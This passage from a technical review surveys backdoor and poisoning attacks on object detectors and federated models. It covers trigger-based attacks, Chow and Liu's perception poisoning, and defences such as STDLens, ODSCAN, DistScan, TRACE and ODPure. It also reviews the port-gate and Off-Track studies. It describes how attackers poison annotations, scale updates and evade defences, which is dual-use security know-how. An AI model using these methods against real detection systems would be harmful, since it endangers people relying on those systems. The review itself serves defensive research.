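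The success rate stayed high as the viewing angle changed, with a low of 95.70% in a video where the person turned through a full circle. The strongest evidence is that real objects activated a backdoor learned from ordinary photographs, without digital editing of the test scenes. The disappearance results are another counterexample to Dunnett and colleagues' claim that the attacker needs to control training.

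The 17,100 frames make the test seem larger than it is. At 60 frames a second, they last less than five minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The test also used only two people and two umbrellas. Zhao and colleagues count a frame as a misclassification if the detector misclassifies the person, but they don't say whether a correct "person" box may remain.

Umbrellas are common, so the backdoor would also activate by accident, and the detector's failure to see anyone under an umbrella would be easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues report that mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by no more than 0.9 points on COCO's 5,000 validation pictures, but only about 75 of those would contain the trigger if it were as common there as in the training set (1.5%). A separate test on people with umbrellas would quickly reveal the problem. In a federation, honest clients would also hold correctly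 annotated pictures of people with umbrellas, which should weaken the backdoor, as correctly labelled examples did in Wang and colleagues' classifier experiments.

Defences that look for a suspicious patch have little to detect here. Detector Cleanse, the defence from BadDet, flagged only 5 of 30 triggered inputs (16.7%) for the misclassification attack and 1 of 30 (3.3%) for the disappearance attack.

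*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses the position of two objects, but its trigger is an overlap between them, such as a person standing partly in front of a sheep. The overlap is meant to change which boxes survive NMS. During training, an extra loss teaches the detector to give the person the highest confidence, then the sheep, then the target class. To turn the sheep into a dog, the attacker also adds a false "dog" box that overlaps the sheep's box. To make the sheep disappear, the attacker adds no boxes and relies on the extra loss to suppress it.

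The supplement to *Phantom* reports success rates on four YOLO versions of 78.5% to 89.2% on COCO and 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. The COCO figures are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test on about 65 cases. Outdoor photographs show the attack working with real cars and pedestrians, including a person the detector labels as a pizza, but the supplement gives no success rate for these outdoor tests. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to the trigger's size and location and fails on detectors without NMS, such as DETR.

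## Perception poisoning: federated detectors attacked without a trigger

BadDet, BadDet+ and DETOUR attacked centrally trained detectors. Chow and Liu (2021), in *Perception Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked detectors that many clients trained together. Their malicious clients changed the annotations of every object in one class, such as "person", but not the images. The resulting detector performs badly on people in general, whether or not a trigger is present.

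The attack is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor in the strict sense, because it has no trigger. The follow-up study *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the malicious updates "Trojaned gradients" and the attack "model hijacking", terms that can misleadingly suggest a backdoor. One could call the person in the image the trigger, but people are far too common in street scenes for the attack to stay hidden as a backdoor does.

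Unlike a backdoored detector, one with a poisoned "person" class fails any ordinary test that measures AP for people separately. Only mAP, the average over classes, might hide the damage. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a loss of 14 points in one of them lowers mAP by just 0.7 points.

### Wrong class, wrong box or no object

The three attacks change different parts of the annotation:

| Attack | Change to each person's annotation | Intended result |
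|---|---|---|
| Class-Poison | "Person" becomes another class, such as "potted plant" | The detector finds the person but gives the wrong class |
| BBox-Poison | The box gets a different size or position | The detector reports a person in the wrong place |
| Objn-Poison | The object no longer counts as present | The detector misses the person |

Objn-Poison is BadDet's disappearance attack without the trigger. In all three perception poisoning attacks, the attacker only poisons the training data and does not scale up the resulting updates. This procedure does not depend on the type of detector, so Chow and Liu call it model-agnostic. However, their published code covers only Faster R-CNN, which is also the detector in the STDLens experiments.

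### How much accuracy the victim class loses

For STDLens, Chow and colleagues split the training pictures at random into 100 equal parts, one per client. The server drew ten clients in each of 200 rounds and combined their updates with FedAvg. Between 5% and 20% of the clients were malicious. Besides VOC, the researchers used INRIA Person, a dataset in which "person" is the only class, so Class-Poison has no other class to use there. The table gives AP for "person", in per cent:

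| Dataset and attack | No attack | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Class-Poison | 52.43 | 45.35 | 39.69 | 38.22 |
| VOC, BBox-Poison | 52.43 | 35.76 | 23.49 | 18.06 |
| VOC, Objn-Poison | 52.43 | 45.02 | 41.61 | 37.61 |
| INRIA, BBox-Poison | 63.49 | 45.03 | 32.51 | 28.73 |
| INRIA, Objn-Poison | 63.49 | 61.05 | 53.91 | 50.18 |

(Chow and colleagues' introduction puts the largest loss at 34.47 points, but the figures in their table give 52.43 − 18.06 = 34.37.)

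With 20% of clients malicious, AP for "car" on VOC fell only from 74.12 to between 71.59 and 72.82. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacks harm only the chosen class. But cars are a fairly easy test. AP for potted plants would be a better test of Class-Poison, which should produce many false detections of them.

The attacks worked even though averaging diluted them. With 5% of clients malicious, about 58% of rounds would contain no malicious client, yet BBox-Poison still lowered the VOC score by 16.67 points. Honest clients also had many correctly annotated people, the condition that weakened Sun and colleagues' attack on handwritten sevens.

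Perception poisoning has an easier goal than a backdoor, which may explain the difference. A backdoor attacker needs the model to give the false answer on most triggered inputs, whereas any confusion about people lowers AP. Under Class-Poison, the detector kept 73% of its normal AP for people even when a fifth of the clients were malicious. AP also doesn't measure how many people the detector labelled as potted plants, so the attack's success rate in the usual sense is unknown.

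Malicious shares of 5% to 20% are also more realistic in a small consortium than in a large fleet of phones.

### Why wrong boxes did the most damage

On VOC, BBox-Poison lowered the score by more than twice as many points as either of the other attacks. Chow and colleagues don't explain why. They say they shrank each person's box "by a factor of 0.10", which could mean by a tenth or to a tenth.

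The results point to the second reading. When one box lies entirely inside another, their IoU is simply the smaller area divided by the larger. Cutting each side by a tenth gives an IoU of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. A detector that learned such boxes perfectly would lose only the people whose boxes already fitted poorly, so it could hardly lose two-thirds of its AP. Shrinking each side to a tenth gives an IoU of 0.01, or 0.10 if the factor applies to the area. A detector that learned those boxes would fail on everyone. (The paper's general definition of BBox-Poison also moves the boxes at random, which could do more harm, but the account of the experiments mentions only shrinking.)

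If the boxes did shrink to a tenth, the attack probably harmed the detector in two ways. A candidate box that fits the whole person barely overlaps the tiny annotated box, so the training software treats it as background, just as if the attacker had deleted the annotation. The detector also learns to draw a small "person" box on part of the body. Objn-Poison has only the first effect.

The way AP counts errors may add to the difference. Suppose the conflicting annotations make the detector draw boxes whose sides are 65% of the correct length. Their IoU with the true boxes is about 0.42, so each one counts as a false detection, and the person inside it counts as missed. Under Class-Poison, by contrast, the detector may draw both a "person" box and a "potted plant" box around someone, and the extra box doesn't reduce AP for people.

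The experiments compare one severe distortion of boxes with two other attacks. A milder distortion might have done less damage than either, so the results don't establish that boxes are always the most fragile part of a detector's training data.

### Finding the malicious clients

Chow and colleagues' defence, also called STDLens, tries to identify malicious clients from their updates and expel them. Every ten rounds, the server checks the updates it has collected since the last check. Chow and colleagues write that nobody had yet proposed a defence against perception poisoning, but the abstract of Chow and Liu's 2021 paper describes one. That earlier defence groups similar updates, which is now the first of STDLens's three steps.

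For this grouping, called spatial clustering, the server takes the output-layer part of each update. It finds the two directions in which these parts differ most and plots each update as a point on those axes. The points for a class should form one dense group if no one has poisoned that class, and two if someone has.

Chow and colleagues prove that a line can separate most honest updates from most malicious ones if:

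(distance between the two groups' means)² ≥ 6φ² / m

Here m is the malicious share, and φ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. If φ is 1, the means must be at least √30 (about 5.5) apart when 20% of updates are malicious, and at least √120 (about 11) apart when 5% are. The condition for the guarantee is therefore harder to meet when there are few attackers, although closer groups may still separate.

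The server can't use the theorem to work out which group is malicious. Earlier defences assumed it was the smaller one, and Chow and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. The first is that malicious clients may happen to be in the majority, as in a round where they made up six of the ten. This objection is weak by itself, since with 20% of clients malicious, a malicious majority would occur in only about one round in 250, and pooling several rounds makes it even less likely. The second, more serious reason is that some updates fall between the two groups, and the three standard clustering methods the researchers tried put the boundary in different places. All three put some honest clients in the malicious group.

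STDLens's second step therefore compares each client's updates over time. A malicious client keeps teaching the model the same error, so its updates stay close together, while an honest client's updates scatter. For each client, the server averages the distance between successive updates in the same group. Suppose a malicious client's updates land at (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.2). Adding the horizontal and vertical changes gives distances of 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. An honest client whose updates land at (−1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) has a mean of 2.75. The server flags as suspect whichever group has the lower average over its clients, even if it is the larger group.

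The last step keeps the server from expelling clients on weak evidence. The server models each group's positions along the main axis as a normal distribution and treats only points within three standard deviations of a group's mean as certain. If the means are 0 and 10 and both standard deviations are 1, positions between 3 and 7 are uncertain. The server puts a client whose update lands at 5 on a watchlist and expels the client if its updates repeatedly land in the uncertain zone.

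### STDLens against two older defences

With STDLens running, AP for people on VOC stayed between 51.95 and 52.41 in all nine combinations of attack and share of malicious clients, compared with 52.43 without an attack. On INRIA, AP stayed about two points below its no-attack level.

Chow and colleagues compared STDLens with spatial clustering alone and with spectral signatures, a defence that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those furthest out along it. All three methods eventually found every malicious client, so the difference lies in how many honest clients they expelled along the way. The table gives precision, the share of expelled clients that were malicious. The number of honest clients expelled, in brackets, follows from the precision if 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, the default in these experiments:

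| Attack | STDLens | Spatial clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-Poison | 100% (0) | 95% (1) | 53% (18) |
| BBox-Poison | 100% (0) | 71% (8) | 26% (57) |
| Objn-Poison | 100% (0) | 53% (18) | 54% (17) |

At worst, spectral signatures expelled 57 of the 80 honest clients. Chow and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the defence keeps removing outliers after most of the attackers are gone, when the outliers are mostly honest clients. They show the effect of these expulsions only in a few example pictures, without AP figures, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost. They also didn't test clipping, added noise or the robust averages from the classifier experiments.

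STDLens finished by round 20 or 30, depending on the attack. "Every malicious client" probably means every one that had taken part by then, since random selection would normally leave two or three of the 20 malicious clients unselected after 20 rounds.

After the expulsions, honest training repaired the detector. When the attackers waited until after round 100 to begin poisoning, STDLens had removed them all by round 130, and AP for people again recovered. This is weak evidence about how long a triggered backdoor would last in a federated detector, because training on honest clients' pictures of people directly counteracts perception poisoning, but few of those pictures would contain an attacker's trigger.

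### Attackers who behave honestly some of the time

Chow and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to hide. In one version, a malicious client skipped the poisoning in 5%, 10% or 15% of the rounds it took part in. Without a defence, AP for people on VOC was:

| Attack | Always poisons | Skips 5% | Skips 10% | Skips 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-Poison | 38.22 | 31.83 | 32.51 | 34.40 |
| BBox-Poison | 18.06 | 22.36 | 26.77 | 27.60 |
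| Objn-Poison | 37.61 | 40.96 | 41.01 | 41.06 |

As expected, BBox-Poison and Objn-Poison did less damage when the attackers skipped rounds, but Class-Poison did more. The Class-Poison result for constant poisoning is probably the anomaly, because among attackers who skipped rounds, those who skipped more did less damage. AP under Class-Poison also varied widely from round to round, so the final figure depends on when training stops. Averaging over several runs, or over the last rounds of each run, would show whether the difference is real.

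In another version, malicious clients poisoned only 80% or 60% of their images. Class-Poison then left AP at 40.03 and 46.01, respectively. STDLens kept AP above 51.5 in both cases.

These tests still favour the defence. Every client had a random share of the same data, so honest updates differed little. A client whose cameras mostly film people in snow might repeatedly land in the uncertain zone, and the server would then expel it for having unusual data. The attackers also controlled only their annotations. An attacker who controlled the training software could add a different disturbance to each update, so that the updates varied as much as an honest client's. STDLens has to follow each client's updates from round to round, so it can't run under secure aggregation.

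### Why scanners for classifiers fail on detectors

A server that can't inspect individual updates can still examine the finished detector. Measuring its AP for each class would expose perception poisoning, but finding a backdoor requires a way to search for an unknown trigger.

One common way to scan a classifier for backdoors is trigger inversion. The scanner searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign many clean pictures to one class, adjusting the pattern step by step to lower a single loss. It flags the model if it finds a pattern that works suspiciously well. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this breaks down for detectors. NMS either keeps a box or deletes it, so a small change to the pattern often leaves the final output unchanged, which gives the search no indication of how to adjust the pattern.

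The scanner also has far more possibilities to search. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 × 300 pixel image, of which about eight survive filtering on COCO. The scanner has no information about which boxes the backdoor affects, where the trigger belongs or where a false object might appear. In a competition that allowed ten minutes per detector, several scanners designed for classifiers needed an average of 50 hours.

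ODSCAN avoids the first problem by working on the candidate boxes before NMS. It reduces the second by narrowing the search in stages:

1. It puts random patches on known objects and notes which wrong classes gain most. It keeps the five most promising pairs of true class and false class.
2. It tunes a trigger near the object, at first giving equal weight to all the relevant candidate boxes.
3. It then weights each box by its confidence in the false class. A box at 0.30 counts 30 times as much as one at 0.01, so the search concentrates on the boxes that the backdoor seems to affect.
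4. It flags the detector only if the trigger works on at least 60% of the pictures, with a confidence of at least 0.8. Adversarial patches also work on clean detectors, but usually with lower confidence.

The scanner needs the detector's weights and about 20 clean pictures per class. On detectors from TrojAI, a competition run by the American research agency IARPA, it classified 94.7% correctly as clean or backdoored, compared with 61.9% for the best of four trigger-inversion methods adapted from classifiers. In the competition's thirteenth round it had an AUC of 0.926, and the next best entry had 0.763. (AUC is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

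### A shift in the raw predictions

In August 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed DistScan, which checks a detector for backdoors without searching for a trigger (*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*). It measures each class's share of the detector's raw predictions, before NMS, on clean pictures. In a clean detector, these shares should roughly match the class shares in the training data. Backdoor training seems to disturb the match even when no trigger is present. For example, if 40% of the training objects were people but 55% of the raw predictions are "person", the attacker may have chosen "person" as the target class.

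The researchers trained 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC and COCO, 216 of them with backdoors. The backdoors made a detector misclassify every object in an image, miss every object, or report many objects that weren't there. DistScan correctly identified whether a detector had a backdoor 97% of the time on average.

That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose each suspicion threshold to maximize accuracy on the same detectors. In a further test, they chose the threshold using only clean detectors. The main test also excludes weak backdoors, because they kept only those that pushed mAP on triggered pictures below 5%. On three attacks from BadDet, with two more types of detector, the mean AUC was 0.87.

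DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. It ignores raw predictions with confidence below 0.0005, and raising that limit to 0.001 cut its average accuracy on Faster R-CNN with COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. For Faster R-CNN, it also needs pictures cropped to single objects; with randomly chosen full pictures, accuracy on VOC fell from 96.3% to 67.6%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that ODSCAN classified all 288 of their detectors as clean. This contradicts the accuracies of 95% to 100% that Cheng, Shen and colleagues had reported for BadDet's global misclassification attack, in which one trigger relabels the whole scene. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that ODSCAN misses this attack because it looks for a change from one particular class to another, whereas a global attack affects all classes. But a detector that relabels everything as "person" also relabels cars as people, so ODSCAN could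 still find that change. The test conditions may matter more. Cheng, Shen and colleagues used synthetic traffic-sign pictures, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues used VOC and COCO and varied the trigger's pattern, size and position. Running both scanners on both sets of detectors would settle the question.

### Checking each picture as it arrives

Another approach examines the pictures a detector receives rather than the detector itself. Many such checks for classifiers change all the pixels in the same way and observe whether the label stays the same, because triggered pictures tend to keep their labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, found that these checks did little better than guessing on detectors. They suggest this is because objects fill only a small part of a typical scene, and a uniform change doesn't distinguish them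 from the background.

The TRACE method changes the background and the foreground separately. It first blends faint pictures of other places into the scene. The detector's confidence in a real car varies with the surroundings, since cars usually appear on roads, but its confidence in a false object created by a trigger hardly changes.

A trigger that makes objects disappear leaves no box to measure, so TRACE also pastes a stop sign at many points in the picture. Detectors recognise stop signs easily almost anywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, however, the sign's confidence drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, normal detection resumes. The two measurements combine into one score:

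suspicion = σ(variation as the sign moves) − σ(variation as the background changes)

The function σ scales both measurements to between 0 and 1. TRACE needs only the detector's outputs and some public images of backgrounds and objects. On COCO, its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 over seven attacks and three detectors, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for BadDet's Detector Cleanse. TRACE did worst against a trigger made of ordinary objects that appear together.

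Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the detector to react to TRACE's changes the same way with and without the trigger. They conclude that this attack fails because it lowers the backdoor's success rate, but many attackers would accept a lower rate in exchange for evading detection. In one setting, the disappearance attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time while TRACE's AUC was only 0.576, close to guessing.

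TRACE can only reject a suspicious picture, but a car still needs to know what is in front of it. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) is designed to recover the correct detections instead. It makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and artificial snow, at three strengths each. An image-restoration model repairs the copies, and the detector processes all of them. ODPure then groups similar boxes of the same class and discards groups of fewer than ten boxes, because real objects should be detected in most copies and the trigger's effect should appear in only some.

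The table gives attack success rates for YOLOv5 on COCO. The chessboard is the pattern used in BadDet:

| Attack | Chessboard, before | Chessboard, after | White square, before | White square, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 94.6% | 1.5% | 95.0% | 62.3% |
| Disappearance | 99.9% | 25.4% | 96.1% | 56.4% |
| Generation | 99.8% | 0.0% | 88.2% | 57.0% |

ODPure also restored mAP under the chessboard misclassification attack from 0.4% to 52.0%, almost its normal level. But it was much less effective against a plain white square, one of the simplest possible triggers. A white square has no fine texture for the damage to destroy, and the restoration model may preserve it as part of the scene. In Zeng and colleagues' own results, which also cover VOC and Faster R-CNN, ODPure reduced the success rate of such triggers by between 22% and 56%, although they say the reduction is more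 than 60%.

The method takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so for now it is better suited to checking stored images than to driving. Zeng and colleagues expect faster restoration models to reduce that time.

### What the checks would need in a federation

All four teams tested centrally trained detectors, not federated ones. None of the checks depends on how training took place, but some of them need information that a federated server may not have:

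| Check | What it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | The finished detector | Weights and about 20 clean pictures per class |
| DistScan | The finished detector | Raw predictions, clean annotated pictures and the number of training objects in each class |
| TRACE | Each picture in use | Final outputs and public pictures of backgrounds and objects |
| ODPure | Each picture in use | Final outputs and a ready-made restoration model |

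DistScan would be the hardest to use. The server never sees the annotations, so it would have to ask every client how many objects of each class it holds. Those counts would reveal something about private data, and a malicious client could report false ones to hide the shift. Even if every client were honest, the model's raw predictions might not match the combined counts, because the server may weight clients equally or draw some more often than others.

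ODSCAN needs about 400 clean images for VOC's 20 classes, which a server could perhaps collect from public sources. TRACE and ODPure need nothing from the clients and could run wherever the finished detector runs.

A federated backdoor may also be harder to recognise than the ones in these tests. TrojAI's backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered pictures, and DistScan's main test excluded weak attacks. Averaging and further training by honest clients could leave a backdoor that works only half the time. ODSCAN might then find no trigger that reaches its 60% threshold, even though the backdoor would still be dangerous in a car.

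## The port-gate study, and why federated detectors were studied late

Perception poisoning needs no trigger. The clearest published test of a triggered backdoor in a federated object detector is *Port Smart Gate Ground Scale Line Pressure Detection using Federated Learning*, a five-page conference paper by Tang, Liu and colleagues (December 2023). A 2024 experiment with a trigger is better documented, but it attacked a federated model that predicts a car's path.

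### Three gates and three triggers

The detector in the 2023 study works at automated port gates with scales in the ground. "Line pressure" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese expression for driving onto a line. If so, the detector detects trucks whose wheels touch the scale's edge line, presumably because such a truck might not be fully on the scale. Each gate trains the model on its own pictures and shares only the weights.

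Tang and colleagues designed three triggers and three ways of using them, which they call "trigger attack operations". They also devised their own metrics and ran experiments on data from three gates. They conclude that federated detectors are vulnerable to backdoors. The abstract doesn't include success rates, the detector's name or a description of the triggers. The three operations might be misclassification, disappearance and generation, but that is a guess.

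A port is in some ways an easier target than a fleet of cars. If each of the three gates is one client, a single malicious gate makes up a third of the federation. Averaging divides its update by only three, so at a server learning rate of 1 the attacker could replace the model by scaling the update by three. A defence that looks for unusual updates would have only two honest ones for comparison, and those may differ because the gates have different lighting and camera angles.

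Gate cameras are also usually fixed, and trucks stop in roughly the same place, so a trigger on a truck could appear at about the same size and position in every picture. In DETOUR's tests, a trigger trained in one corner of the picture mostly failed elsewhere, but that weakness would matter less at a gate.

Tang and colleagues write that nobody had explored backdoors in federated object detection. This is defensible if a backdoor requires a trigger, because Chow and Liu attacked federated detectors in 2021 without using one. In March 2023, Chow and colleagues had already named implanting a backdoor as one way for a malicious client to hijack a federated detector, but their own experiments only changed annotations.

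### A trigger that bends a predicted path

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the Off-Track Attack. Their network looks at a photograph of the road and predicts the car's path as 17 points with three coordinates each, or 51 numbers in all. The points lie at set distances, from 5 to 155 metres ahead. (The paper gives no unit, and a stray factor in its formula would put the last point at 1,355, so these distances are a reconstruction.)

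The photographs came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which covers driving in 14 European countries. Garg and colleagues simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious. The server drew ten cars in each of 30 rounds and combined their models with FedAvg. Each car got 60 new photographs each round, because a real car might have to delete old ones to save space. On average, one malicious car took part per round, but about 30% of rounds would have had none.

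The attacker adds a red square to 30% of a malicious car's photographs (18 of 60), so about 3% of all the training photographs carry the trigger. An attacker targeting a classifier would then change the label, but here the attacker has to choose a false path. Garg and colleagues tried making the car turn near the end of its path, go straight, or zigzag. They judged only the turn successful, so they moved the last five points of the correct path to the right. Going straight may have failed because many roads are already nearly straight, so the false path would differ little from the true one.

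Changing the square's colour (red, green or white) or adding more squares made no difference to the attack. In the main experiments, the square was 10% of the picture's height. The attack still worked at 16% but weakened when the height fell to around 5%.

A square in the centre of the picture worked best, but Garg and colleagues rejected it as too hard to arrange on a real road. Instead, they put the square at a random position in each photograph, which often got past the defences. They attribute the centre's advantage to the model's attention to the road there. But a square over the road also hides part of it, which could cause errors even in a model without a backdoor.

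Garg and colleagues did not report an attack success rate. They measured the average distance between the predicted and true paths, once on ordinary photographs and once on photographs with the square. A successful attack should leave the first error low and raise the second:

| Defence | What the server does | Error, ordinary photographs | Error, with the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
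| None | Averages all the models | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| LFR | Excludes clients according to their effect on the combined model's loss | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| Loss Defense | Excludes clients according to their loss before averaging | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| PCA Defense | Excludes clients whose models look unlike the others | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the models closest to their neighbours | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |
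| FLTrust | Compares clients' models with one the server has trained | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LossFusion | Runs LFR and Loss Defense, then keeps the model with the lower loss | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |

(The paper prints a difference of 0.33 for LFR, but the two errors give 0.39.)

Garg and colleagues contradict themselves about these figures, calling Loss Defense and LossFusion effective in their results but writing in their discussion that the attack evades every defence. The figures don't show which is right because they don't include the error of an unpoisoned model on photographs with the square. If the square raises the error by 0.19 just by hiding part of the picture, Loss Defense stopped the backdoor completely, but if hiding part of the picture has no effect, more than half of the backdoor's effect survived.

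An average error also gives little idea of what the car would do. The error is averaged over all 17 points, but the attacker moved only five. If the scores are in metres and all the extra error without a defence fell on those five points, each would be off by a further 0.33 × 17/5, or about 1.1 metres. That is less than the width of a lane, at points 95 to 155 metres ahead. The same average could come from a slight bend in every photograph or a sharp turn in a few. The error is also averaged over the last ten rounds of training, and in the one run that Garg and colleagues plotted, the error on triggered photographs rose only towards the end.

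The Multi-Krum result illustrates the problem. It had the smallest difference, yet when Garg and colleagues looked at individual predictions, the path still followed the trigger. A more useful measure would have been the number of triggered photographs in which the path ends at least, say, two metres too far to the right.

In the one physical test, a person stood by a road in Singapore and showed the square on a computer screen. Garg and colleagues then edited the person out of a copy of the photograph. A model trained under LossFusion predicted a reasonable path for the edited copy, but for the original it predicted a path to the right, the opposite of the intended direction. LossFusion therefore did not always stop the attack. But this is only one scene, and the edit removed the person as well as the square. A photograph of the same person with a blank screen would have been a better comparison.

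They also argue that if a malicious client gets past the defence in one round, every client will have the backdoor from then on. Every client does receive that round's model, but honest training may weaken the backdoor afterwards. The malicious cars could take part until the last round, so the experiment doesn't measure how long the backdoor lasts after they stop.

A path's coordinates are continuous, like the position and size of a detector's box, so the Off-Track Attack is some evidence that a false continuous target can survive averaging. But the network predicts exactly one path per photograph. Its training does not match candidate boxes to objects or use an object-presence loss, and NMS does not filter its output.

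### Near misses since 2024

The port-gate study seems to have had no clear successor by October 2026, though another short conference paper would be easy to miss. At least two later attacks could be mistaken for successors.

*Improved Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Density-Adaptive Data Poisoning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on the detection dataset COCO. Like DBA, the attack splits a trigger among malicious clients, but it adapts each piece to the client's own data. It also limits the malicious updates so that they resemble ordinary ones. The researchers report a main-task accuracy of 92.44%, which is 8.04 points higher than DBA's, and an attack success rate of 91.68%, which is 10.29 points higher.

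These figures probably describe a classifier. The abstract mentions neither bounding boxes nor mAP, and an mAP of 92.44% would be far above the 50.4% that the DINO detector reached on clean COCO images in the BadDet+ experiments. Researchers can use COCO for classification by cropping out single objects or giving each image one label.

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) attacked federated "video anomaly detection", which here means labelling each whole surveillance video as normal or abnormal, without drawing boxes. The four clients represented agencies whose data contained different kinds of incident, and one client was malicious. The trigger was low light, so the attacker relabelled dark videos of abnormal events as normal. As in Neurotoxin, it changed only weights that training rarely updates, and it scaled the update by 1.5.

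Under FedAvg, the success rate peaked at 77.1% when the malicious client attacked continuously and at 56.7% when it attacked intermittently. Clean accuracy fell by 7.51% and 1.66%, respectively. After the intermittent attack ended, the success rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds.

These rates are hard to interpret because a model that guessed between the two labels would have a success rate of 50%. Dark videos are also hard to classify without any attack. If an unpoisoned model missed 30% of abnormal events in the dark, the success rate might never fall below the 25% threshold, even if honest training completely removed the backdoor. That threshold is also half the one used for A3FL and in BackFed, so the lifespans are not comparable with theirs.

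### When the necessary pieces existed

Nobody seems to have studied why researchers were slow to test triggers on federated detectors. The dates, model sizes and dataset choices are documented, but any link between them and the delay is an inference.

A lack of federated detectors does not explain the delay, since *Real-World Image Datasets for Federated Learning* (2019) already included federated versions of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The experiments in *RPN* (2020) also trained YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, split among ten clients. A survey from the same year, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), covered object detection and federated learning as separate areas of backdoor research, so researchers could have combined the two by then.

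The most convincing explanation is that backdoors in centrally trained detectors were also little studied until 2022. *Deep Learning Backdoors* had already described an attack on a traffic-sign detector when Chan and colleagues wrote in May 2022 that nobody had studied such backdoors, but work of this kind was unusual. In November 2022, Luo and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks still targeted image classifiers, and in 2024 *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* described research on detectors as limited.

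The first major federated attack on classifiers came about a year after BadNets (2017). The port-gate study came 19 months after BadDet, so the first federated experiment on detectors was not especially late once researchers had started to attack centrally trained ones. The lack of further experiments since then is harder to explain.

### The cost of simulating many detectors

Simulating federated detectors takes a lot of memory and computing power. According to *Real-World Image Datasets for Federated Learning*, YOLOv3 has 61,556,044 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one client's update is about 246 MB, and ten clients' updates are about 2.5 GB. The paper's version of Faster R-CNN has 137,078,239 parameters, or about 548 MB per update. The researchers ran their experiments on a server with eight graphics cards.

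Smaller detectors are possible. For *NIPD* (2023), a benchmark for federated person detection, researchers replaced YOLOv3's convolutional layers with lighter ones, which removed nearly half the parameters. Pruning then removed more than half of the rest with little loss of mAP. Together, these steps would reduce the 246 MB to roughly 60 MB.

Transmission matters less in a simulation than in a real federation, because all the clients can run on one machine. The 2019 benchmark saved the models to disk and loaded them again instead of sending them over a network. Training time is probably the greater burden. A 640 × 640 image has 400 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and a thorough study needs many runs. By contrast, one of Garg and colleagues' experiments, which used a network designed for mobile phones, took only 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

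Tools for larger experiments also arrived late. *FedPylot* (2024), which runs on high-performance computers, came out six months after the port-gate study. Its developers believed it was the first federated framework for YOLOv7 suited to large-scale experiments.

The resources needed probably discouraged some researchers, but they did not make the work impossible. Chow and colleagues had already trained Faster R-CNN with 100 simulated clients, and adding a trigger to some of the pictures would have required almost no extra resources.

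### Uneven data and missing metrics

Differences between clients' detection data are also awkward to simulate. A Dirichlet split relies on each image having one label. If a street scene contains three people and a bus, giving a client the bus also gives it the people, so the method has no direct equivalent for detectors.

Uneven data is a weak explanation for the delay, because it did not stop researchers from attacking federated classifiers. Researchers could also avoid it by dividing the images at random, as Chow and colleagues and the *RPN* researchers did.

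The lack of an agreed measure of success doesn't explain the late start either, since Chan and colleagues studied four kinds of backdoor without one. It is still an obstacle, as Tang and colleagues devised their own metrics, and Dunnett and colleagues later found fault with several measures used for centrally trained detectors. The lack of an agreed measure may better explain why there has been so little follow-up, because a benchmark can't rank attacks without a common definition of success.

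### Benchmarks and a misleading survey

Researchers probably also choose classifiers because existing benchmarks support them. A team with a new classifier trigger can test it with Dao and colleagues' ready-made BackFed code, while a team working on detectors would first have to build the federation, then adapt the attacks and defences to bounding boxes. BackFed appeared in 2025, so it can't have caused the earlier delay, but researchers had been testing the attacks it collects on classifiers for years. In August 2026, Kaur and colleagues observed that researchers still evaluate most federated backdoors on images, text or graphs.

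Surveys may have obscured the gap. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists DPatch, an attack on object detectors, among "physical backdoor" attacks. By the survey's own description, DPatch adds a pattern to test data and optimises it with a loss function, which makes it an adversarial patch. Nothing in the description involves poisoned training or a federation. But from the listing, a reader could conclude that someone had put a backdoor into a federated detector six months before the port-gate study.

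The survey's definition of a backdoor is also confusing. Liang and colleagues write that backdoor attacks do not change training labels, and treat label changes as a separate kind of attack. This definition would exclude DBA, which the survey lists as a backdoor in the same section, because DBA's malicious clients relabel every picture that carries a fragment of the trigger.
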